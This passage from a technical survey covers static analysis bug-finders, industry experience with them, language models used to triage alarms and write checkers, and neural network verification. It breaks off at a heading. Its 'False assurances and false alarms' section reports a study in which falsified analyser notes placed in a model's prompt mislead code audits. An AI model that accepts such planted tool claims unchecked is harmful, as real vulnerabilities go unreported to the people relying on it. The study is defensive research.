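*Outcome Logic* (2023) argues that O'Hearn's triple combines two separate ideas, that a state is reachable and that a description may leave states out. Separating them gives a single logic that can prove both correctness and the presence of bugs. *On Extending Incorrectness Logic with Backwards Reasoning* (2025) adds a way to reason backwards from a program's result, which O'Hearn's original rules do not generally allow.

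A version for multithreaded programs appeared in 2022. According to *Mizzle* (2026), it covers bugs that depend only on the order of execution, but not those that arise because one thread passes data to another. *Mizzle* presents a complete logic for concurrent programs, meaning that every true statement in it has a proof, and applies it to bug certification involving AI agents.

### Real bugs that nobody wants to fix

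A proof that an error can occur does not show that anyone should fix it. In OpenSSL 1.0.1h, Pulse-X found 280 latent issues beyond the 26 it reported. One was in `file_ctrl`, a function that crashes if its first argument is null. The error triple is true, but the developers had left the code unchanged in the 2021 version. Le and colleagues think it is not a real bug, and they found no reason to fix many of the other latent issues either.

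The manifest-error test filters out such cases, but it does not measure importance. Le and colleagues do not apply it to memory leaks. They report latent leaks too, because a leak is rarely the caller's fault and is usually easy to repair. Developers later fixed 7 of the 14 latent leaks that Pulse-X reported in the old version. This exception is based on what programmers care about, which cannot be derived from the logic.

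A manifest error can also be nearly harmless. The `app_malloc` bug occurs only when the computer runs out of memory and the program uses the version from the test code. The maintainer's fix makes the program stop deliberately instead of crashing.

Facebook's check for dead stores in C++ is a purer case. A dead store is an assignment whose value the program never uses:

```c
int n = 0;
n = count_items();
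```

If a program sets a variable to 0 and never uses that value, a report of a dead store is correct. But deleting the assignment doesn't change what the program does, and some programmers set every variable to 0 out of habit. Blackshear and colleagues say that this check has no false alarms in theory, yet over six months programmers fixed only 70 percent of the reported dead stores in the same code change. The other 30 percent were not all harmless. Some programmers may have fixed the problem in a later change, and others may have only renamed a file, which can make an old problem look new.

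## How many bugs the tools find and how developers respond

Even when every report is correct, as with Facebook's dead-store check, programmers may leave many of the reported problems unfixed. Four measures of bug-finders are common, and a tool can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose a program contains 1,000 bugs. A tool makes 100 reports, 80 of them about real bugs, and developers fix 70. Over the next year, crashes reveal 50 of the other bugs, including 5 of a kind the tool checks for.

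| Measure | What it means | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | share of all the bugs that the tool reports | 80 of 1,000, or 8% |
| False-alarm rate | share of the reports that are false alarms | 20 of 100, or 20% |
| Fix rate | share of the reports that developers resolve | 70 of 100, or 70% |
| Observed missed bugs | bugs that came to light in another way although the tool has a check for them | 5 |

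This tool misses 92 percent of the bugs, though its makers know of only five misses. Developers fix 70 percent of the bugs it reports.

A company can count, over time, the bugs its developers fix and the bugs it knows the tools missed. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires someone to judge every report, which Facebook's engineers consider far too time-consuming when the code changes thousands of times a day. A company can't measure the detection rate directly in live code, because nobody knows how many bugs the code contains.

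### Tests on known bugs

Researchers test the tools on code whose bugs they already know. Delaitre, Stivalet and colleagues, writing for the US standards agency NIST, list three requirements for such a test: enough cases for reliable statistics, knowledge of where the bugs are, and relevance to real software. Tests with planted bugs easily meet the first two, but the bugs are often small changes to a single instruction and easy to spot. Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, cite a test on planted bugs in which Infer found 79 percent of the vulnerabilities.

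In 2018 Habib and Pradel, in *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?*, ran three tools, including Infer, on 15 Java projects with 594 known real bugs. They checked by hand whether each promising alarm pointed to the bug. Together the tools found 27 of the 594, or less than 5 percent. Variants of the existing checks could have found some of the others, but many were mistakes about what one particular program should do and matched no general pattern.

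Lipp and colleagues did their own test in 2022, on security vulnerabilities. They ran five free tools and a commercial one, which they do not name, on 27 C programs with 1.15 million lines and 192 known vulnerabilities. The results depend heavily on what counts as finding a vulnerability:

| What counts as a find | Missed by the best single tool | Missed by the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Any alarm in at least one affected function | 47% | 30% |
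| An alarm of the right general kind in at least one affected function | 70% | 57% |
| An alarm of the right general kind in every affected function | 80% | 69% |

Combining tools helps because they find different bugs. Infer and two of the other free tools did poorly alone, but most of the best combinations included them. Habib and Pradel also found that the three tools they studied mostly caught different bugs. Bessey and colleagues call it an "open secret" that even a much better tool rarely finds everything a weaker one does.

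Under the most lenient rule, the best combination of tools found 34 more vulnerabilities than the best single tool. It also flagged about 8,300 more functions, or 15 percentage points more of the 55,203 total. That is roughly 240 extra functions for each extra vulnerability. Some of those functions may contain undiscovered bugs, so this ratio is only a rough guide to the number of false alarms.

The tools did best on memory errors and missing checks for unusual conditions. Another 19 vulnerabilities involved either poorly checked input or the order of execution, as in endless loops. Together, the six tools found only two of these 19 with the right kind of alarm.

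Lipp and colleagues also observe that Flawfinder, which searches the code's text for risky function calls, found about as many of the vulnerabilities as the far more sophisticated CodeQL under the two more lenient rules in the table. The comparison is unfair to CodeQL because the researchers counted it as missing all the vulnerabilities in one group of programs, 59 of the 192, after it had produced no results there in more than two weeks.

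Such benchmarks include many bugs that the tools were not designed to catch. Tomassi and Rubio-González instead ran five Java tools, again including Infer, on 102 real null-pointer failures from 42 projects, a type of bug that all five tools check for. The tools found 30 of them, so a bug-finder that specialises in a property can still miss most violations of it.

### Alarms in the right place for the wrong reason

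An alarm in a vulnerable function may have nothing to do with the vulnerability. Running the tool again after the repair is one way to test this. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* does so for 20,000 versions of C and C++ code, half vulnerable and half repaired. It counts a version as flagged if the tool raises a qualifying alarm in any file the repair changed.

| Tool | Vulnerable versions flagged | Repaired versions flagged |
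|---|---|---|
| Infer 1.1 (2021) | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Infer 1.2 (2024) | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Infer 1.3 (2026) | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| CodeQL (2026) | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% |

Only Infer 1.2 flagged vulnerable code noticeably more often than repaired code. For the other versions and tools, an alarm gave almost no indication of whether the known vulnerability was present.

In the web-traffic program HAProxy, for example, CodeQL warned of a possible overflow in a file that contained a vulnerability, so the warning counted as a find. But the repair made the program reject messages with an empty length field and didn't change the line CodeQL had flagged. CodeQL gave the same warning on the repaired version.

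The study also inspected the cases behind the largest drops in each tool's score. In these cases, only 6 of 39 CodeQL findings and 2 of 620 Infer findings touched a line that the repair changed. The cases are not a random sample, and a useful alarm need not be on the repaired line. In one example from Lipp and colleagues, a calculation overflows on one line, and three tools correctly mark later lines where the program uses the result. An alarm on repaired code may also point to a different, real bug. Even so, the most lenient rule in Lipp's table probably credits the tools with many coincidental matches.

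Results on newer benchmarks are no better. *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (2026) reports an average false-alarm rate of 80.3 percent for tools that check Rust programs. None of the tools' reports of division by zero, deadlocks, out-of-bounds writes or buffer overflows were correct.

The benchmark VLoc Bench tests four static analysers and 27 language models on 500 real vulnerabilities. Each system receives a type of weakness and must name the files that contain it. According to *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026), the best system scored 0.229 on a scale where 1 means naming all the right files and no others, so locating vulnerabilities in a large codebase is difficult for other methods too.

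### From a nightly list to comments on new code

Facebook at first ran Infer every night on all of its Android code. Infer's developers went through the reports by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the programmers who seemed best able to fix them. The developers believed that fewer than 20 percent of the reports were false alarms, but the programmers fixed almost none of the issues assigned to them.

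The team then had Infer comment on each code change during code review, before the change was merged. The fix rate rose to over 70 percent, although the analysis and its false-alarm rate had not changed.

Facebook's programmers gave two reasons why bug reports worked better during code review than in a nightly list. First, to deal with an item on the nightly list, they had to drop their current work and recall code they might not have touched for months, whereas during review they were already thinking about the code. Second, the person who caused an old bug may have left the company, while a comment on a new change nearly always reaches someone responsible for it.

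By default, Infer comments only on issues that a code change introduces. It recognises old issues by comparing the bug type and error message, ignoring line numbers because they shift when someone adds code above.

The comparison was not a controlled experiment. The nightly trial involved only a few dozen issues in old code, much of which had presumably been running without trouble, so the programmers may have been right to leave some of those bugs alone. But the difference between almost zero and 70 percent is large enough to show that a fix rate depends on much more than the tool's accuracy.

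RacerD, Infer's check for data races, had a lower fix rate of roughly 50 percent. Programmers still valued it, because races are hard to track down in any other way, and they made more than 2,500 fixes in the year to March 2018. In the same year, Facebook observed only three data races in its Android apps that RacerD had missed, and it traced all three to mistakes in RacerD's own code. The true number may be higher, because a race that causes a rare crash may never be recognised as a race.

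Facebook reported in 2019 that Zoncolan, which follows untrusted data through the website's code, detected 43.3 percent of severe security bugs. That percentage covers only known bugs, whether found with Zoncolan, in manual security reviews or through Facebook's bug bounty program. People acted on about 80 percent of Zoncolan's reports.

Facebook also knew of about 11 bugs that Zoncolan had missed since its introduction more than two years earlier. Facebook counts a bug as missed only if Zoncolan has a rule for that kind of vulnerability. Zoncolan found 43.3 percent of the severe bugs, and other methods found the rest. Since so few bugs counted as missed, nearly all the severe bugs that other methods found must have been of kinds for which Zoncolan had no rule.

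Facebook tolerates more false alarms from Zoncolan than from Infer, because a security hole can do more harm than a crash and specialists can screen the reports. In six months, Zoncolan caught 211 severe issues during code review, where only about a third of its issue categories were active, and another 122 in code that was already part of the website.

### Google's limit on unwanted reports

Google chose simpler checks. Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018), in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, explain that the company had no infrastructure for analysing connections between procedures across its two billion lines of code. A typical check looks for a call with its arguments in the wrong order:

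```java
checkNotNull("uid was null", uid);   // wrong
checkNotNull(uid, "uid was null");   // right
```

The function is supposed to stop the program if its first argument is null. In the wrong version, the first argument is the error message, which is never null, so the check always succeeds.

Google had earlier failed three times to get its programmers to use FindBugs, a Java tool, routinely. In the first attempt, in 2006, it posted the results of a nightly run on a web page that few people visited. In the second, a team sorted the new warnings by hand and filed bug reports. During a dedicated week in May 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed reports for 44 percent of them, but only 16 percent of the warnings led to a fix. Many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix.

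The third attempt showed the warnings during code review, as Facebook later did with Infer. It ended in 2011, partly because too many unwanted reports had made users distrust the tool. FindBugs also sometimes presented old issues as new. Showing reports at the right moment is therefore not enough.

Google now measures what Sadowski and colleagues call effective false positives, which are reports that lead to no positive action by the developer. These include correct reports that nobody understands, but not wrong reports that lead somebody to improve the code. Google gives the example of a check that flags calls to `contains`, which looks for a value in a table, because the programmer may have meant `containsKey`. If the programmer did want to look for a value, the report is wrong, but changing the call to `containsValue` still makes the code clearer.

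A compiler check that can stop a build must produce no effective false positives. For checks shown during code review, the limit is 10 percent of reports. Sadowski chose this number "somewhat arbitrarily" but found it suited developers well.

Before Google turns a check into a compiler error, its engineers fix every existing violation in the codebase and send the proposed fixes to the teams that own the code. In a survey of developers who received a proposed fix, 57 percent were happy about it, 41 percent were neutral, and 2 percent complained, for example about "busywork".

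The strict limit probably helps explain why Google keeps its checks simple, but simple checks miss some bugs. When Facebook looked at its fixes for null pointers, data races and security issues in 2017, more than half were for bugs that involved several procedures. Checks that analyze each procedure in isolation would have missed them.

### True reports that users reject

Coverity had to satisfy programmers at hundreds of companies, many of whom knew little about static analysis. Bessey and colleagues found that a false-alarm rate above 30 percent easily caused trouble, because people began to ignore the tool. For established checks they aimed for less than 20 percent, and when they had to choose, they usually preferred reducing false alarms to finding more bugs. The first few reports mattered most, because users tended to dismiss the whole tool if the first three or so were false.

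More surprisingly, users also rejected true reports. At one trial, Coverity flagged code like this:

```c
unsigned p[4];    /* cells 0 to 3 */
p[4] = 1;
```

One programmer wrongly insisted that the C standard allows a program to write one cell past the end of an array. Another defended a loop whose body could never run by claiming that a loop always runs at least once. When people do not understand a report, they usually label it false, which lowers their trust in the next one. Bessey and colleagues had hoped to solve the problem of false alarms with better technology, but this cycle convinced them that they could not.

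Coverity withdrew checks whose reports were hard to explain. For many years it did not look for concurrency errors such as data races, because they were hard to explain to many users, though not especially hard to find. Sophisticated analysis remained useful for suppressing false alarms, because users did not have to understand the suppressed reports.

*Security Notifications in Static Analysis Tools* (Tahaei, Vaniea and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which participants answered questions about how to correct insecure code. Without a tool's messages, 96 percent got at least one question wrong, compared with 86 percent with messages from SonarQube and 67 percent with messages from SpotBugs.

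Managers can also have reasons to dislike a better tool. At one company, Coverity's tool found about 2,400 errors, and programmers fixed around half of them. A new version then reported 3,600. The manager was furious because the upgrade seemed to undo the team's work and because the old version had missed so many errors. Coverity tries to keep the change in results below 5 percent per release, which rules out some improvements to the analysis. Customers with more than about 1,000 reports often set them all aside and fix only new ones.

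Vassallo (2019) interviewed 11 industry experts who use static analysis and surveyed other developers. Most paid attention to different kinds of warning depending on whether they were writing code, reviewing it or running automatic checks on a finished change. They were also reluctant to adjust the tools' settings, so they often saw the default warnings. Among the projects in the study, 66 percent had rules on using particular tools, but only 37 percent enforced them for new contributions.

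Many developers mainly want fewer warnings. In *Challenges with Responding to Static Analysis Tool Alerts*, Imtiaz, Rahman and colleagues (2019) examined 280 Stack Overflow questions and found that developers most often asked how to ignore or filter alerts.

### Why benchmarks and companies disagree

In benchmarks, the tools miss most known bugs, yet companies report large benefits from using them. This is partly because benchmarks measure the share of known bugs a tool finds, while companies count the issues their programmers resolve. Between 2014 and 2019, Facebook's programmers resolved more than 100,000 issues reported by Infer, but in a codebase of tens of millions of lines, Infer could still have missed most of the bugs.

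The benchmarks also contain an unusual selection of bugs. A bug normally enters a public collection after it has got past the compiler, the reviewers and the tests, and often a static analyser as well, so mistakes that a tool catches within minutes are left out. Similarly, in Google's survey, developers considered 74 percent of the issues that the compiler flagged to be real problems, but only 21 percent of those in code that had already passed review and testing. Wimmer and Schwalb looked for bugs that had reached users in two industrial case studies, and found none that their two Java tools could have detected.

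This selection makes the benchmarks understate what a tool catches early. It also makes a company's count of fixes overstate the tool's benefit, because tests or reviewers would have caught many of the same bugs later. Haldar draws this conclusion in *Bug finding and static analysis in the real world* from Google's trials of FindBugs, which found many bugs but few that caused serious problems in use. The main benefit was finding bugs sooner.

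Companies can also fit the rules to their own code, as Facebook did with Zoncolan, whereas benchmarks mostly test the rules that come with the tool. *Can Static Analysis Tools Find More Defects?* (It Will Never Work in Theory, 2023) describes a study in which Mehrpour and LaToza tried to express problems that people had found in code review as rules. They concluded that static analysis might be able to detect up to three quarters of these problems. This estimate assumes that somebody writes all those rules, and no existing tool comes close to it.

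The company figures come from people with an interest in the tools. Facebook's figures come from engineers who built Infer and Zoncolan, Google's from its tool developers, and Coverity's from staff describing a product they sold. Their accounts are more believable because they include failures, such as the nightly list, the three attempts with FindBugs and the abandoned concurrency checks. But outsiders cannot repeat the measurements because the code is private.

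Imtiaz, Murphy and Williams (2019), in *How Do Developers Act on Static Analysis Alerts?*, studied five open-source projects that used Coverity. Developers fixed between 27 and 50 percent of the alerts, depending on the project, and typically took months. These rates are well below the 70 percent that Facebook reported for Infer during code review, but far above the rate for its nightly list. None of these rates measures how many failures the fixes prevented. Measuring that would require comparing software built with a tool to similar software built without it.

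## Language models that judge alarms and write checks

Sorting a tool's alarms and writing the rules behind them is slow manual work. Researchers now give parts of it to language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text and code. A model can classify alarms as true or false, identify the functions that an analyser should treat as dangerous, or write a new checker, and the consequences of a mistake differ between these tasks.

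### Judging alarms at Tencent

The Chinese company Tencent runs its own analyser, BkCheck, on every code change. Developers review each alarm, and a second reviewer re-examines those they consider false. Each round takes about 10 minutes. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, collected 433 reviewed alarms from Tencent's advertising software:

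| Alarm | False | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Null pointer | 107 | 29 |
| Division by zero | 139 | 19 |
| Out-of-bounds access | 82 | 57 |
| Total | 328 | 105 |

The researchers left out alarms with incomplete code. Counting those, more than 90 percent of the alarms were false.

They first simply asked four models whether each alarm was a real bug. Depending on the model, this removed 26 to 52 percent of the false alarms but also dismissed 16 to 38 percent of the real bugs.

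The best method they tried, LLM4PFA, gives the model smaller questions. Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis*, illustrate it with a false alarm in Linux that comes down to this:

```c
bool ready = false;
if (info != NULL) ready = true;
/* ... many lines ... */
if (ready) send(info->key);
```

An analyser that does not connect `ready` with `info` warns that `info` may be null in the last line. LLM4PFA collects the conditions for reaching the faulty operation, here that `ready` is true. A model then infers the values that the variables can have if `info` is null, here that `ready` is false. It translates these conditions and values into a script for Z3, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can hold together. Since `ready` cannot be both true and false, LLM4PFA dismisses the alarm. Z3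 checks the script exactly, but the model supplies the values, and a wrong value can hide a real bug.

On the Tencent alarms, LLM4PFA gave these results:

| Model | False alarms removed | Real bugs kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 75% |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 98% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 88% |

Even the version with Claude Opus 4 lost about 13 of the 105 real bugs, and the one with GPT-4o lost about 26. Another hybrid method, which gives the model a lot of surrounding code at once, removed 84 to 96 percent of the false alarms and kept 65 to 86 percent of the bugs. Companies like Tencent expect to keep at least 90 percent of the bugs, so Du and colleagues suggest replacing only one of the two human reviews. LLM4PFA took less than a minute per alarm and cost at most 12 cents. The models' explanations also cut the time for a human review from about 10 minutes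 to 3.

The models did best on division by zero and worst on null pointers. The functions on which every method failed were on average 96 lines longer than usual and had 21 more conditional statements. Unusual pointer operations and deeply nested data structures also caused errors. BkCheck's alarms mostly concern short pieces of code, which probably made the task easier. Tencent's reviewers supplied the reference answers, so a model that wrongly dismissed a bug was marked correct if both reviewers had also dismissed it.

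A model can judge one set of alarms well and another poorly. *ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on alarms from CodeQL, a tool that searches code with written queries. A model scored 1 if it kept every real alarm and no false ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.910 on an artificial test suite but 0.372 on alarms from seven real projects, where GPT-5 scored 0.955.

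### Supplying the missing rules

A model that only judges alarms cannot find bugs that the analyser does not report. Taint analysis, for example, misses a dangerous flow if nobody has listed its source or sink. *IRIS* (Li, Dutta and Naik, 2024) uses a language model to fill in those lists.

One of their examples is a known vulnerability in the Java library cron-utils. Text from outside could end up in an error message, which the program passed to a function that treats parts of its input as code. CodeQL can follow such a route, and its lists cover more than 360 library modules, but they did not include this one's source and sink. IRIS found the vulnerability in four steps:

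1. CodeQL listed the outside functions that the library calls, and the inputs of its own public functions.
2. A model labelled them as possible sources or sinks for this kind of vulnerability.
3. CodeQL used the labels to trace data through the code, and found eight routes from a source to a sink.
4. The model read the code along each route and dismissed five as false alarms. The real vulnerability was among the three that remained.

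Of 120 known vulnerabilities in Java projects, IRIS with GPT-4 found 55 and CodeQL with its own lists of sources and sinks found 27. IRIS's number fell to 36 when CodeQL's sinks replaced GPT-4's, and to 24 when CodeQL's sources replaced GPT-4's. On average, about 85 percent of the routes IRIS reported in a project did not pass through the known vulnerability, compared with 90 percent for CodeQL. Some of those routes may lead to other real problems. When the researchers inspected 50 alarms by hand, they considered 27 potentially exploitable.

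IRIS replaces CodeQL's lists instead of adding to them, so a weak model can make the results worse. With the small model Llama 3 8B, IRIS found 19 vulnerabilities involving file paths, three fewer than CodeQL alone.

A model can also write the whole CodeQL query. *Less Is More* (2026) reports that one such system, QLCoder, succeeds on 53.4 percent of the vulnerabilities collected for IRIS. But as *ARQ* (2026) points out, QLCoder works from published information about each vulnerability. Its task is therefore quite different from finding an unknown one. *Neuro-symbolic Static Analysis with LLM-generated Vulnerability Patterns* (2025) combined model-written queries with IRIS's labels and found that the two had complementary benefits.

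### Writing a checker from a bug fix

Coverity's developers wrote a new check after Heartbleed. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *KNighter*, automate that kind of work for Linux. One of the fixes they start from added the middle line here:

```c
p = devm_kzalloc(dev, size, GFP_KERNEL);   /* ask for memory */
if (!p) return -ENOMEM;                    /* added by the fix */
p->count = 0;
```

A model reads the fix and describes the underlying mistake, which is using the result of `devm_kzalloc` without checking it for null. It then writes a plan and turns it into a checker for the Clang Static Analyzer. If the checker does not compile, the model gets the error messages and tries again. KNighter accepts the checker only if it prints more alarms on the old code than on the fixed code.

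The checker then runs on all of Linux. A model judges a sample of five alarms and revises the checker if it labels too many of them false. In this example, the checker had not recognised a null check written as `if (unlikely(!p))`. The revised version must avoid those false alarms and still distinguish the old code from the repaired code.

From 61 fixes, KNighter produced 39 checkers that passed the test on the code before and after the fix, and 37 remained after the run on all of Linux. Processing each fix cost about 24 cents. A model judged 90 of the checkers' reports to be real bugs, and the researchers confirmed 61 of those. Most of the false reports occurred because the checker missed a condition that made the code safe. KNighter did poorly on buffer overflows and on memory that a program uses after freeing it, because finding these bugs often requires knowing exact values or the order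 in which threads run.

Checkers from another 100 fixes for null pointers brought the total to 92 new bugs. The bugs had been in Linux for an average of 4.3 years. Developers confirmed 77 and fixed 57. Smatch, a tool with hand-written checks for Linux, reported none of the real bugs that KNighter found.

The model that sorts KNighter's alarms dismissed no real bugs in a sample of 79 alarms, but only seven of those alarms were real bugs. A model that misses a third of all real bugs would still catch all seven about 6 percent of the time. Mistakes in the checkers are easier to find, because anyone can read a checker, rerun it and correct it.

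### False assurances and false alarms

Many systems include an analyser's findings in the model's prompt. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested whether models detect when those findings are wrong. It used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each consisting of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. Eleven model configurations performed 16,572 audits in total, each of a single function.

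A simple analyser supplied notes about which checks protect which operations. In some audits the researchers falsified the notes. A false assurance claimed that a vulnerable function contained the missing check, and a false alarm claimed that a repaired function still lacked it. The model could disprove either by reading the function. The researchers compared these audits with others in which the notes about the same operations were true. For the model deepseek-chat, the results were:

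| | With true notes | With false notes |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions it recognised | 75% | 64% (false assurance) |
| Repaired functions it cleared | 67% | 79% (false alarm) |

False alarms helped the model because it usually looked for the check it was told was missing and found it, but false assurances misled it because it often moved on when told that a check was there. It disputed at least 80 percent of the false alarms but only about 28 percent of the false assurances. When the researchers asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79 percent of the false alarms and 76 percent of the false assurances.

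Liu and Gao then wrote down their prediction and tested seven more models. False assurances significantly reduced the detection of vulnerable functions in four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven configurations. True notes raised accuracy by about 2 points in the two configurations tested with full notes, a difference that could be due to chance.

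Telling the model to be careful did not reliably help. The best wording gained 18 points on the functions used to select it but only 7 on new ones, and the smaller gain could again be due to chance. A separate step that checked every note and showed the model the refuted ones worked better. In a test on new functions, it raised deepseek-chat's detection rate in the presence of false assurances from 54 to 66 percent. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

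A model that judges alarms therefore gets the kind of claim it tends to check. It is more likely to miss a mistake when the system also tells it that a pointer is valid or a path is impossible. The experiment may understate this risk, because real analysers can make mistakes that are harder to spot than those invented for the experiment.

### What happens to the proof

Airbus's first analysis of one control program with Astrée produced 467 alarms. A model that dismissed all the false alarms and kept the real ones would have saved the engineers a lot of work, but it would not have proved the program free of run-time errors, because the argument would depend on hundreds of judgements by the model. If the model kept 88 percent of real errors, as the best version did at Tencent, each real error would have a 12 percent chance of being dismissed. Bug-finders such as Infer don't have this problem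 because they don't try to prove that a program is free of errors.

*Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) describes a system in which a language model does the reasoning. The model assumes that a function's preconditions hold, looks for memory errors, and keeps only the preconditions that callers must still meet. This resembles Infer's procedure summaries, but the verdict comes from the model's reasoning, so a convincing mistake can be accepted as a proof.

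The proof survives if the model only makes suggestions and a sound tool checks them. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quokka*, do this with loop invariants. One of their examples asks whether a variable can equal 700. In a loop like this one, it cannot:

```c
int x = 3;
while (x < 1000 && more()) x = x + 7;
/* can x be 700 here? */
```

Intervals cannot show that `x` is never 700, because 700 lies between the smallest and largest values of `x`. A model might suggest the invariant that `x` leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. Quokka uses a conventional verifier to check whether this holds every time the program reaches the top of the loop, and whether it implies that `x` is never 700. Both are true here, the second because 700 is a multiple of 7, and together they prove the result. If the model had suggested a remainder of 4, the verifier would have rejected it without drawing a false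 conclusion.

Wei and colleagues tested Quokka on 866 programs with an average of 52 lines, which is tiny compared with Airbus's programs. The best model, GPT-5.2, suggested 710 invariants that the verifier confirmed. With a limit of 60 seconds per program, these helped the verifier solve 21 programs that it could not solve alone. With 500 seconds, they helped it solve only one more than it could alone, so the main benefit was speed. *SpecSyn* (2026) has models write a verifier's specifications for real programs. It refines the specifications by testing whether they can distinguish a program from deliberately altered versions.

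*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents EVIDENT, a system that keeps part of the guarantee. For each alarm, a model writes a small program that sets up the surrounding conditions and runs the suspicious code. The sound analyser Frama-C then checks whether the error can occur in that program. Its result applies only to the small program, which may differ from the original. For example, if the model assumes that an input lies between 0 and 16 when it can also be negative, Frama-C may prove the small program safe even if the original is not.

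EVIDENT therefore allows the relevant numerical inputs to take any value of their type, and checks that the small program includes the route described in the alarm. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these checks do not prove that every real bug survives. They tested EVIDENT on 200 alarms about Android drivers, 40 of them real. With four different models, it removed 49 to 64 percent of the false alarms and lost none of the real bugs. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision itself, it dismissed 11 to 18 of the 40 real bugs. Losing none of 40 is encouraging, but it is consistent with a true loss rate of up to about 7 percent.

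### Models that read code without an analyser

A model can also look for vulnerabilities without an analyser. When Liu and Gao had models audit functions without notes, deepseek-chat recognised 45 percent of the vulnerable ones. A related model that reasons before answering recognised 78 percent, but it also called most of the repaired functions vulnerable, so it was not much better at telling the two versions apart.

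These results are weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026. The reasoning models ran at a low setting, and none of the models could look at other files, although a function's safety often depends on its callers. VLoc Bench used whole codebases, and even its best system scored low, but it tests for particular known vulnerabilities, so a system can score low while finding others.

The great advantage of using a language model to look for bugs of any kind is that nobody has to write a rule first. The model can detect behavior the developers did not intend, even if the mistake matches no general pattern. As models improve, they may well replace many hand-written bug-finding rules. But a model's failure to find errors does not prove that a program is free of even one kind of error. Proving that still requires a sound check, though a model may do much of the work needed for the check to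 succeed.

Narrow checks are also easier to repeat. The Tencent researchers ran every query three times and took the majority answer because the models' answers varied. Yang and colleagues estimated in 2025 that having a model read Linux thoroughly could cost hundreds of dollars, which is cheap for an occasional audit but expensive for every code change. Linux calls `devm_kzalloc` more than 7,000 times. Once a model has written a checker for that function, an ordinary computer can recheck all those calls whenever the code changes.

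## Checks of single properties in neural networks

A neural network computes its output in a series of layers, each of which combines the numbers it receives using fixed coefficients called weights. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. Training sets the weights automatically, so a network has no lines written for a known purpose, such as calls to `lock()`, for a checker to find. But an analyser can read the weights as it reads source code, and calculate what the network can compute from a whole set of inputs.

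The strongest checks prove that a property holds for every input in a given set. Weaker checks test an explanation of the network on a sample of inputs, or train a detector that looks for a trait in the activations but provides no guarantees.

### Intervals in a network

Suppose that a network has two inputs, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, each between 0 and 1. They feed a layer of two neurons, h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub>, which feed one output y:

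h<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>)

h<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>)

y = h<sub>1</sub> − h<sub>2</sub>

ReLU, a standard operation in neural networks, replaces a negative number with 0 and leaves any other number unchanged. The weights here are all 1 or −1. The property to prove is that y is never negative.

The interval rules for programs also work here. They give [0, 2] for x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> and [−1, 1] for x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>. Applying ReLU to both ends of each interval gives [0, 2] for h<sub>1</sub> and [0, 1] for h<sub>2</sub>, so y lies in [−1, 2]. The network has no loop, so the analysis ends after one pass and needs no widening. But the interval for y includes negative numbers, so the analyser must raise an alarm.

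The alarm is false, because y can be −1 only if h<sub>1</sub> is 0 and h<sub>2</sub> is 1. But h<sub>1</sub> is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and then h<sub>2</sub> is 0 too. As in the analysis of programs, intervals do not record how two values that depend on the same inputs are related.

The best current tools keep part of this connection by bounding each neuron with straight lines. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. It follows that

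y ≥ (x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>) − (x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> + 1)/2 = 0.5x<sub>1</sub> + 1.5x<sub>2</sub> − 0.5

The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 0, so y is at least −0.5. This bound is better than −1 but still doesn't prove the property. The tool then splits the problem into two cases. If x<sub>1</sub> is at least x<sub>2</sub>, the second ReLU changes nothing and y equals 2x<sub>2</sub>. Otherwise h<sub>2</sub> is 0 and y equals x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>. Neither can be negative, which completes the proof. Splitting on every neuron whose sign is uncertain could produce 2<sup>n</sup> cases for n neurons, so the tools split one neuron at a time and stop as soon as the bounds are good enough.

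Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018), in *AI²*, used abstract interpretation to build the first sound analyser for convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images. In one test, they started with an image of a handwritten 8 and allowed any brightening of its 84 brightest pixels. This gives more than 10<sup>1154</sup> possible images, and AI² proved in a single pass that the network would classify all of them as an 8. The analyser handled networks with up to 53,000 neurons.

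AI² can use zonotopes, which are symmetrical shapes with parallel opposite sides. In the two-neuron example, the possible values of the pair (x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>) form a diamond. A zonotope can describe this diamond exactly, while a pair of intervals describes a square with twice the area. With zonotopes, the analysis loses precision only at the ReLU.

The test with the 8 checks local robustness, which means that small changes to one given input do not change the network's answer. A proof of local robustness covers only images close to that input, so it does not show that the network recognises other images of an 8. Nobody has a formal definition of "an image of an 8" that a tool could use to check for this broader property.

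### The 2026 verification competition

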